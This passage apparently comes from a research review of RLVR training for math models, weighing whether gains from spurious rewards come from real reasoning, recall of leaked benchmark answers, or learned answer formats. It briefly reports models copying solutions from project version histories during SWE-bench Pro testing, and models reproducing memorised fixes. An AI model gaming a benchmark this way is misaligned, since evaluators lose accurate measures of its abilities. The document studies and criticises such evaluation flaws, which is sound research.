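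The formula does not account well for the smoother curves either. Chen and colleagues saw clear differences between models that started near 50% accuracy and models near 70%, but by their formula, the standard deviation of the damage is only about 8% smaller at 70% than at 50%.

They also find that when most rollouts are correct, more of the damage comes from groups where the coin flip leaves correct answers unrewarded than from groups where it rewards wrong ones. This is true, but the average push towards correct answers is still zero. The account may help explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise.

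### The same rollouts, two learners

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested more directly whether the rollouts determine the outcome. They used two saved copies of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. The task was school-style arithmetic, with newly generated problems that the model could not have memorised.

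Each copy generated a set of rollouts, and the researchers assigned each rollout a reward by coin toss. They then trained both copies on both sets, so the two copies learned from identical responses and rewards. They ran each combination 16 times, for 500 updates per run.

| Source of the rollouts | Learner | Accuracy before | Best run after | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained copy | Pretrained copy | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 points |
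| Pretrained copy | Mid-trained copy | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Mid-trained copy | Pretrained copy | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Mid-trained copy | Mid-trained copy | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The best runs made large gains, but the mean gains are modest. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points in the mean. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, no more than the pretrained copy did with the same rollouts. The last two rows give a sounder comparison. Without its best run, the mid-trained copy still gained nearly 12 points on average, compared with about 2 for the pretrained copy.

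The learner therefore affects the outcome even when rollouts and rewards are identical. This counts against explanations based only on how many wrong answers the coin rewards, since that number was the same for both learners. Mao and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on reachability, their term for how far a model can improve from its present state under a given kind and amount of training. This describes the difference between the two copies but doesn't explain its cause.

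In a second experiment, the researchers took a copy of the model from later in mid-training, when its accuracy was 20.5%, and trained it with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random tokens. In one version, the prompt kept the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line in a set format. In the other, the entire prompt was random. They ran each version 32 times.

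The best run with the instruction finished at 68.5% on real arithmetic problems, while no run without it ever scored above 23%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The model could not have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions with random rewards, so the instruction must have brought out behaviour that it already had, and some sequences of random updates made that behaviour more common. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be shallow, and that the model may, for example, just produce answers more reliably. Part of the gain may come from learning to follow the answer format that the instruction specifies.

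These results are largely compatible with the earlier finding that spurious rewards do not help OLMo2, because the two studies used different models and tests. Shao and colleagues trained the finished OLMo2-7B and tested it on MATH-500, whereas Mao and colleagues trained unfinished copies and tested them on simpler arithmetic. Even in the second study, the gains appeared at some points in mid-training and not at others. In a separate set of runs, in which the model wrote fresh rollouts as it learned, the copy from the table gained 26.8 points on average, because four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training copies, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three copies gained more than 10, so a test of one finished model could easily show no gain.

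True rewards became effective much earlier than coin tosses. At the end of pretraining, true rewards raised accuracy on these problems by an average of 79.5 points from a baseline of 2.5%, while coin tosses added 4.3 points. After only 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped. Mao and colleagues saw a similar order in OLMo-3-7B, but SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller model, never made large gains from coin tosses. In the models that did, mid-training seems to make abilities easy enough to elicit that random updates can bring them out, at least sometimes.

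### Failures and false labels

Some researchers have not found that random rewards reliably help. Oertell and colleagues (2025) argued in *Heuristics Considered Harmful* that the reported gains come from details of the training algorithm and from faulty evaluation. According to Chen and colleagues, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning in the Oertell team's experiments and sometimes made it worse. The untrained model's reported score may also have been too low, making the gains look larger. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include the spurious-reward results in a list of papers whose reported scores differ from official or standardised ones.

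Oertell and colleagues used different training problems from the original experiments, cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, halved the batch size and used a learning rate one fifth as large. These differences could matter, and the lower learning rate alone could hide an effect that depends on chance. Because random steps mostly cancel, the distance they cover grows only with the square root of their number, so steps one fifth as large need about 25 times as many updates to go equally far. The results show that random rewards don't dependably improve a model, but don't establish that the original gains were errors.

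One problem with the wrong-label result is that some of the labels were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the "incorrect" labels from the original experiment and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key. For others, the checking program failed to recognise the right answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang then did a fuller check using GPT-5 Pro, a second model as judge and samples read by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems whose labels were wrong.

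After training on the cleaned set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels, compared with 5.0 points lower in the original experiment. The wrong labels now did no better than a reward for putting anything in a box. This supports the original paper's suggestion that wrong labels work partly as a format reward, since a response can match a label only if it ends in an answer the program can read.

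Zhu and Kang overstate their results when they conclude that the earlier claims of robustness to noise are invalid. Their model trained on truly wrong labels still beat the base model when each had one attempt per problem, so those labels raised the usual score. With several attempts, it fell behind the base model by up to 6.1 points, while a model trained on correct labels stayed ahead. They also used ten times the original learning rate, so the wider gap may not come from the cleaner labels alone.

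They also tried another kind of noise, giving each problem a random number as its answer. Accuracy ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model's. This is consistent with the coin-toss result. A coin-toss reward does not depend on the response, so it cannot consistently favour any kind of answer. When the answer is a fixed random number, only responses that happen to give that number earn the reward, and these will usually be bad ones.

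The same distinction runs through a wider survey of faulty rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their frequency. If errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the useful part of the reward shrinks by a factor of

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the chance that a wrong answer earns a reward and ρ⁻ the chance that a correct one does not. Training should still work when J is positive, only more slowly. A fair coin has a J of zero and should produce no learning, only drift.

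Experiments by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, fit this well. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped on 40% of problems (J = 0.2), close to the 75.9% it reached with accurate rewards. It learned nothing when rewards were flipped on half of the problems. However, this was the general-purpose Qwen model, and coin tosses had been the least reliable reward for that model in the original study too. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the problems had flipped rewards.

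By the same formula, wrong labels should do harm, because they never reward a correct answer, which makes ρ⁻ equal to 1 and J negative. But they helped, so their errors must depend on more than correctness. A likely factor is that they reward only responses with a readable final answer, which can teach a model something useful about how to respond even when every rewarded answer is wrong.

### Points of agreement and dispute

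Despite their disagreements, these studies support a few common conclusions. A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must draw on abilities the model already had, prompted by the text of the problems. Different models, and even different stages of the same model, respond very differently. Spurious rewards sometimes come close to true ones on familiar tests, but true rewards work for more models and work better on new problems. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone proposing a new reward test it on several families of models and compare it with a spurious one.

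Researchers still disagree about whether coin-toss rewards produce an upward trend or only a wide spread of outcomes with some lucky runs. Clipping could produce a trend, but gains are also frequent without it, which suggests that clipping is not the whole cause. Settling the question would require running many seeds with and without clipping, using one prompt, and measuring mean gains on new problems. Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, apart from a few runs on QwQ-32B.

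Clipping or chance could make a shortcut spread even if it earns no more reward than reasoning, which would be an exception to the break-even rule. Clipping could amplify a shortcut simply because it was already common, while chance could make it take over in some runs and vanish in others. The growth of a shortcut during RLVR therefore doesn't prove that the reward favoured it. Training the same model with rewards assigned by coin toss, over several seeds, would show how much of the growth happens without the verifier.

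## How much of the improvement is recall of leaked test answers?

Spurious rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores much less on AIME 2025, which was released after the model, than on older tests. Contamination would explain the difference. If the older problems and their answers were in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning may have made the model better at recalling them, which wouldn't require an accurate reward. Part of the improvement from true rewards on the older tests could then also be recall.

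### Completing half-shown problems

Wu and colleagues had no access to Qwen's pretraining data, so they tested whether the model had memorized the test problems. They cut each problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text and let the model continue. The completion rate is the share of problems whose missing text the model reproduces exactly, and the answer accuracy is the share for which its continuation contains the correct answer.

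The completion rates from the first 60% of each problem, in per cent, differ sharply between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given only the first 40% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed the text of 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems. This is hard to explain unless the problems were in its training data.

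Answer accuracy is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, and 72.2% when given the full text. Llama-3.1-8B solved 2.4% of the shortened problems, but it solved only 1.6% of the complete ones under the same conditions, too few for shortening them to cause a noticeable drop. The instruction-trained version of Llama, a fairer comparison, solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, which suggests that some shortened problems still contain enough information to solve or guess.

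A model that remembers a problem may still work out the answer. The partial-prompt test shows that recall is possible, but not that the model relies on it. Shao and colleagues found that the same model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems.

### Newly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called RandomCalculation to see what spurious rewards do without leaked answers. A program randomly combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The expressions take 1 to 20 steps to evaluate, and no model can have seen them before.

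The answers often run to many decimal places, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be paid. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,500, the reward is 0.495. A wrong answer can therefore get a reward of about one half if it is close to the correct one.

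Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping another 300 of each for testing. With correct rewards, the model's average score rose steadily and passed the best score the original model reached in 16 attempts. Random rewards and rewards for matching a common wrong answer made training unstable and produced at most small gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which are higher for worse answers, quickly destroyed the model's performance.

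Wu and colleagues conclude that the spurious gains on MATH-500 come from leaked answers, not strong mathematical ability. But their comparison with arithmetic also changes the training problems and the type of reward. For MATH-500, they trained models on ordinary mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, while for arithmetic they trained and tested models on long expressions and used graded rewards.

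The paper's explanation of the difference also weakens the conclusion. In MATH-500 solutions, the numbers related to the answer already had high probabilities before training, so clipping could push them higher. In ten-step arithmetic, a typical probability was about 0.5, where clipping has little effect. If this explanation is right, random rewards should help with any problem where the model is already confident, whether it remembers the answer or can work it out.

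### Looking for recall inside the network

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* investigates the mechanism of recall by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that Shao and colleagues had trained using spurious rewards. It calls a problem leaked if the base model got it wrong and the trained model got it right, and stable if both got it right.

They first tracked perplexity. For an answer of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(y_t | question, earlier answer tokens))

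For example, a two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4. Over 150 steps of training on wrong labels, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while the perplexity of the full text rose. On LiveMathBench, perplexity stayed high. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, perplexity rose for both the answers and the full text.

The researchers infer that training strengthened a direct link from question to stored answer and damaged the model's general handling of language. The perplexity formula includes no worked solution between the question and the answer, so a fall in answer perplexity suggests recall. However, learning the expected answer format would also raise the probability the model gives to those answers. Perplexity on ordinary text rises in Llama and OLMo too, so that rise is not distinctive.

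The researchers then used activation patching, copying the trained model's activations at one layer into the base model and measuring how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. Copying from the feed-forward blocks, which many researchers regard as a store of facts, restored more accuracy than copying from the attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text. Accuracy recovery was high from the early layers up to layer 20 of 28, then dropped sharply at layer 21.

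Patching alone therefore marks a boundary after layer 20 but doesn't single out the layers just before it. Other measurements narrow the location. The internal states for leaked and stable problems diverged most at layers 18 to 20, and replacing parts of the feed-forward blocks changed the model's predictions most around layers 21 and 22. The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that the later layers adapt to this signal.

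They tested the idea by resetting feed-forward weights in the trained model to their values before training. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the problems labelled as leaked.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78 | 50 |
| Trained model | 98 | 88 |
| Trained model, layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Trained model, layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |

Layers 18 to 20 matter more for the gain than layers 21 and 22, but they don't produce it alone. When the researchers kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 and reset the rest, accuracy on the Minerva problems was 46%, below the base model's 50%.

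Finally, they picked ten neurons in a layer and scaled the neurons' activity up or down. At layer 18, turning them down lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. Scaling had no systematic effect on LiveMathBench. The changes are modest, and some improvement from turning the neurons up is unsurprising because the selection method favoured neurons that promote the correct answer's tokens.

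### Were the "leaked" problems leaked?

The weak point of this work is its definition of a leaked problem. Any successful training turns wrong answers into right ones, so the label partly assumes that the improvement came from recall. The base model should also have failed all of these problems, yet the first row of the table shows that it solved 78% of the MATH-500 group when the researchers retested it. Many of them must be problems that it usually solves but happened to miss the first time.

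The choice of benchmarks has a similar flaw. The researchers studied MATH-500 and Minerva because scores on them changed most under spurious rewards, and they treat both as contaminated. The partial-prompt test supports this for MATH-500. For Minerva, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 1 of 272 problems when given the first 60% of each. The researchers found that it completed more of the newly solved Minerva problems after training, but this is much weaker evidence of a leak.

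LiveMathBench is a useful control because the researchers applied the same wrong-to-right label to problems the model could not have seen. Accuracy on that group stayed at 70% whichever layers they reset, so the label alone doesn't produce the pattern. But the stable problems on LiveMathBench were more sensitive, which the researchers attributed to differences between the two groups. Similar differences could also contribute to the MATH-500 result.

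Training with spurious rewards doesn't always leave these traces, since they were absent in Llama and OLMo. But neither model improved much, so these results can't establish that the traces are specific to recall. Establishing that would require running the same tests on a model that gets better at problems it has never seen.

A later test in the paper tries to estimate how many successes depend on recall. If a classifier applied to the model's state at layer 19 indicates that a problem looks leaked, the program halves the activity of 50 neurons. The program did this for 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had turned from wrong to right, and the model no longer answered 19 of the 128 correctly. The 128 problems make up 25.6% of the benchmark, and the 19 make up 3.8%.

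The true share could be larger, because the intervention is mild and the researchers think the memory is partly spread over other layers. It could also be smaller, since changing 50 neurons might disrupt some fragile but genuine solutions. The unchanged scores on LiveMathBench and AIME 2025 can't show whether the intervention harms reasoning, because the classifier never triggered it on those benchmarks.

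### Planting a leak

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, avoided the labelling problem by leaking the tests deliberately. They continued pretraining four small models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Google's Gemma 3, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and made a clean and a contaminated version of each. They trained both versions on about 25 billion tokens, but the contaminated version's first 2 billion included five copies of the test sets from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short Python problems.

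The contaminated versions' scores jumped when pretraining reached the test problems, then fell back to roughly the level of the clean versions as pretraining went on. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on problems outside the test, using either GRPO with true rewards or supervised training on worked solutions. In nearly every case, the contaminated versions regained an advantage of 2 to 4 points.

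GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so by the paper's method the 95% margin on each gap is between 3 and 4 points, not counting variation between training runs. The agreement across models and tasks is more convincing than any single gap.

After GRPO, the contaminated versions also did slightly better on two tests that had not leaked, while supervised training helped only on the leaked ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that the models learned some general skill from the leaked material during GRPO. One of the two tests, GSM-Plus, consists of altered GSM8K problems, so recall could still help there. That objection doesn't apply to the other test, the programming benchmark HumanEval. But the leaked material used the same prompt wording as the evaluation, and the models may have become used to that wording.

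### How recall can lie unused

A model may fail to produce a stored answer because the prompt doesn't look like the training text that contained it. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, with and without its chat template, the standard markers around a conversation. Adding the template lowered answer accuracy from 53.6% to 20.2%, although the weights and the problem text were the same.

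Other possible continuations can also keep a model from giving a stored answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines one MATH-500 problem for which the trained model sometimes wrote the correct answer, 4, and sometimes wrote 3. Even when it wrote 3, some later layers pushed the output towards 4, but the signal at layer 19 was weaker than in the successful attempt.

Reinforcement learning can change both conditions without using any test problems. It alters how the model responds to every problem, including how it begins and where it puts the answer, and these changes may happen to bring out memorised text. The effect can be more direct if the training problems also appeared in the pretraining data. Recalled answers to those problems earn the true reward, and by the break-even rule recall will spread if it succeeds more often than reasoning does.

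### Gains that leaked answers cannot explain

Contamination cannot explain all of the improvement, because Mao and colleagues found that training OLMo-2-7B with random rewards improved its performance on newly generated arithmetic. They also found gains on questions about invented facts, which no pretraining data could contain. In both cases, later copies of the model gained more.

This seems to contradict the results on RandomCalculation, but the two sets of problems differ greatly in difficulty. An experiment with only a few runs could also easily miss gains as erratic as OLMo's.

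Leaked answers may not be sufficient to produce the gains either. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with random rewards, it did not make gains similar to those of the 7-billion-parameter version, though it may have seen the same test problems. However, the smaller model may have memorised less, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found weaker signs of leakage in it. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the spurious gains unresolved because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

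There is less doubt that some of the improvement from true rewards is real. After training with them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on new arithmetic problems than in the best of its 16 attempts before training, and recall of test answers cannot explain that. For MATH-500, no experiment has cleanly separated recall from other causes of the gain. The planted leaks added at most about 4 points, but they used only five copies of a test, and Qwen's pretraining data may have contained far more.

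### Newer models and benchmarks

Qwen3, the generation after Qwen2.5, has the same problem. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters completed 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of the problems, so recall grew with model size. None of them completed any problem from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

The internal evidence for Qwen3-8B is more mixed. Training with spurious rewards greatly raised its scores, but activation patching showed no peak in the middle layers, and the changes in the feed-forward blocks peaked at layer 33 instead of layer 21 or 22. So the details of the mechanism in Qwen2.5-Math may not carry over even to the most closely related models.

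The finished version of Qwen3-8B, after all of its later training, completed only 5.8% of the MATH-500 problems. It may have stopped continuing text in the way the test requires rather than forgotten the problems, since it still answered 21.4% of the shortened problems correctly. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), models first learned benchmark problems through supervised training and then went through GRPO. The more GRPO training they had, the less their probabilities differed between problems they had seen and problems they had not, which is the difference that most detectors measure, even though the models had not forgotten the problems. If a detector finds no contamination after reinforcement learning, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model never saw the problems.

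Large commercial models have also been trained on test problems. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini produced details of both from just a task's ID.

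Flawed tests were the other reason for dropping the benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem statement never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. Such a test favours recall over skill, because a model that has seen the original fix can reproduce the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while reasoning about one of them it mentioned the software release that had introduced a parameter missing from the problem statement. OpenAI did not compare the models before and after reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how much it contributed.

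OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of leakage there. It later withdrew that recommendation after finding faults in roughly 30% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories during the test, so they did not need to remember the answers.

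## How much of the improvement is learning the answer format?

A benchmark score can also rise without recall or better reasoning if training only teaches the model to put its answers where the scoring program reads them. Some of the gain from RLVR certainly comes from this. The share ranges from almost none to nearly all of the gain across comparisons, depending on the model, the prompt and the scoring program.

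### How a correct solution scores zero

A model may solve a problem but leave out the box or tags that the scoring program searches for. The prompt may use a chat template that was absent from the base model's pretraining data, which disrupts its responses. The response may reach the length limit before the final answer. The parser may also be too strict, for example accepting only a letter when the model has written out the whole option.

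Suppose a model gets 70% of problems right and formats 70% of its answers properly. If the two are independent, it scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Training that only perfected the formatting would raise the score to 70%, a gain of 21 points without one more correct answer. If training also raised the share of correct answers to 80%, the score would rise by 31 points, and 21 of them would still come from format. In general,

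strict accuracy ≈ lenient accuracy × share of answers in the expected format

where lenient accuracy counts a correct answer wherever it appears in the response. Independence is an assumption, but Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that the product stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the measured strict accuracy in all six conditions they compared.

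RLVR tends to fix formatting errors quickly, because the verifier used in training usually fails to recognize the same badly formatted answers as the one used in testing. A correct answer without tags gets no reward, so GRPO discourages it as strongly as a wrong one. Proper formatting helps on every training problem the model can solve and hurts on none, whereas a surface heuristic may succeed on some problems and fail on others.

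### Starting scores that were too low

In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several celebrated gains came largely from underestimating how well the model performed before training. They checked seven papers: *Spurious Rewards*, one that trained a model on a single problem, three that rewarded a model for its own confidence, one that rewarded agreement among a model's own answers, and one that replaced the verifier with the probability of the reference answer. They compared the starting scores in these papers with Qwen's official figures or with those in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a standardised evaluation. Most of the reported starting scores were far lower. In several papers, even the trained model scored below the properly measured starting score.

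For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, *Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of 49.4%, and the standardised evaluation gave 64.3%. Measured from the higher figure, the gain from coin-toss rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from true rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. These smaller figures may understate the gains, because a better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures without re-testing the trained models, so their essay shows that the gains are uncertain but does not establish their true size.

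They also concede that some of their comparisons are not entirely fair. Qwen's official scores come from few-shot prompts, which include worked examples, while some of the trained models answered without any. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a remedy that requires no training.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single problem. In a later revision of the abstract, they attribute only 8.6 of those 37.6 points to anything beyond format correction. Across six benchmarks, the average gain was 18.1 points, 7.0 of them beyond format correction. They report that format correction also explains a similarly large part of the gain from training on their full set of 1,209 problems.

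The problem, about wind pressure on a sail, could not have taught the model much mathematics. Before training, the model usually completed every step except the final cube root. The answer key also gave 12.8, although the correct value rounds to 12.7.

In a June 2025 follow-up post, Shao and colleagues, writing as the Spurious Rewards team, accepted that different prompts lead papers to report different starting scores, which makes absolute scores hard to compare. They maintained that their own results held across several prompts.

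### What a prompt can change without training

A model's score before training can be an unreliable baseline. Without any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with placeholder Latin as its prompt than with Qwen's default prompt. The Latin also beat the two other published prompts that Shao and colleagues tried.

That increase is nearly as large as the 21.4 points from coin-toss training. The Latin contains no mathematics and no advice on how to answer, so the default prompt must have kept the model from showing much of what it could already do. A gain of about 20 points on this model and benchmark is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning, though the similar size of the two gains doesn't prove that they have the same cause.

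Chat templates have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official template sharply lowered the MATH-500 scores of both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Neither base model had learned to work with the template, so training that begins with it starts from an artificially low score. When Wu and colleagues repeated the spurious-reward experiments, most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only restored the score it had achieved without the template before this training. The instruction-trained version, which had already learned the template, gained very little from the same training.

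Wu and colleagues interpret this convergence as a sign of recall, but recovery from an unfamiliar template would look the same whether the model has memorized the problems or can solve them.

### Scoring the same responses twice

Scoring each response both strictly and leniently isolates format more directly. Du and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained with a reward that required a correct answer in tags or a box. They tested the model after 600 steps, and again after continuing training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. The table gives percentages, with a separate baseline for each test.

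| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Correct tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, first test | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| After short training | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |
| Before training, second test | 5.0 | 30.0 | 10.8 |
| After longer training | 40.8 | 40.8 | 98.3 |

Short training more than tripled strict accuracy, but lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. Longer training raised lenient accuracy by 10.8 points, a modest but more convincing improvement in the answers themselves. If longer training had improved only the tags, strict accuracy would have reached about 29.5%. By that estimate, learning the format accounts for roughly two thirds of the 35.8-point gain in strict accuracy.

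Du and colleagues also looked for the change inside the model. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from the base model and every checkpoint from the short run, so that each feature had the same meaning across all of them. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic signs, mathematical delimiters and breaks between steps. Those that weakened responded more to the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

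To test whether these features caused the gain, the researchers added the strengthened ones to the untrained model's activations. The share of responses with correct tags rose to 60.0% and strict accuracy to 19.2%, roughly matching the results of the short training run. Adding random features did not have this effect.

A separate test used 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards when it always chose the most probable token. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 samples per problem, and a single sample was correct 23.5% of the time. This is sharpening on an easy benchmark, where training made correct answers the model could already produce more likely. With only 29 problems, however, the base model could still be unable to solve up to about 10% of such problems, at 95% confidence.

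Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, found even larger differences between strict and lenient scores. They trained four instruction-tuned models on school word problems and asked them to write the final answer after four hash marks. The lenient program used the last number in the response if it found no answer after the marks.

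| Model | Strict accuracy, before → after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 → 75.4 | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 → 41.5 | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 → 91.6 | 13.9 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 → 85.4 | 19.8 | 4.1 |

Rewording the request raised the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%, so most of its strict gain could be achieved without training. When the researchers rewarded correct answers with or without the hash marks, the model's average strict gain from training fell from 62.7 to 7.3 points.

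Lenient grading programs make mistakes too, so Chang and colleagues had two people independently judge 625 responses from three of their experiments. By these judgements, the small Qwen model's actual answers improved by 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on how the researchers counted unresolved cases. The sampling error is large enough that the true change could be zero or negative, but the gain under strict grading was clearly larger than the improvement in answers.

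These experiments tested models on the kind of problem they had trained on. Lyu tested whether mathematics training transfers to multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with scoring programs from public code, but only 4.0 points when the same responses were scored with a single program that accepted both boxed and plain answers. By this measure, 82% of the original gain came from answer format. When language models read the responses instead, the share was 77%.

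On questions where neither model reached the length limit, the share of readable answers that included a box still rose from 34.7% for the base models to 81.9% after training, so cut-off responses were not the main cause of the increase.

On Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with RLVR, format explained only 2.1% of the gain, with a margin of error of about 20 points. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, so training had little formatting to correct. This exception may be due to the model's size, its pretraining or the training recipe, and one pair of models isn't enough to tell which. The result is still a good reason not to apply the 82% figure to larger models.

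### When the learned format becomes a problem

A learned format can also make a model worse at following instructions. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to put its answers in a box, then asked it to put them after hash marks instead. Before this training, the model followed that request in 95.5% of responses. After training, the share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. Nearly all the responses that didn't follow the request had a box instead.

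This matched test for format shows that, in most runs, training made the model rely on boxes when it had not done so before. On these problems, the damage mostly affected how the model reported its answers. A program that read the whole response found almost no difference in accuracy between models trained on the two formats, whichever format the prompt requested.

On the harder MATH-500 problems, the format sometimes interfered with the answer. In 67 of 500 responses, a model trained to use hash marks put the correct value in a box and then a wrong value after the hash marks. In one case, it boxed −50 and then wrote 50.

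Format errors can also become more common during training when the training check is looser than the final test. *R2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a GRPO run in which the reward required only that reasoning tags and answer tags be present, while the test program required each to appear exactly once. On the first 100 GSM8K test problems, the share of responses with format errors was 0.125% after 100 steps, 2.75% after 2,000, 6.875% after 2,500 and 46.625% after 3,000.

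In one of these responses, the model correctly calculated that 16 glasses would cost $64 but spread its reasoning over six tagged blocks. A reader who saw only the strict score could conclude that the model had lost the ability to do arithmetic.

The reward neither favoured nor penalised the extra tags. They may have spread by chance, as behaviours can under random rewards, or because they happened to appear more often in correct responses. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

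### Separating format from reasoning

The easiest control is to score the stored responses of both models again with a second, more lenient program. This needs no further training, but the result depends heavily on the program chosen. On one set of ARC-Challenge responses, Lyu's scoring programs gave results ranging from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 30.6. In a pilot with a Llama model, even the lenient program measured a 19-point loss, because training had moved answers to places the program did not check. Researchers should therefore read a sample of responses by hand, especially those on which the programs disagree.

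Few-shot prompting can test whether a few examples in the prompt improve performance as much as training does. In one comparison by Du and colleagues, the examples nearly matched training on GSM8K but not on MATH-500.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Trained, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| Trained, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

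When the base model is given examples in its prompt, the gain from training shrinks from 36.4 points to 1.2 on GSM8K and from 25.4 to 16.2 on MATH-500. The 16.2 figure may still be too high, because the same examples lowered the trained model's score on MATH-500 by 16.4 points and may have lowered the base model's score too.

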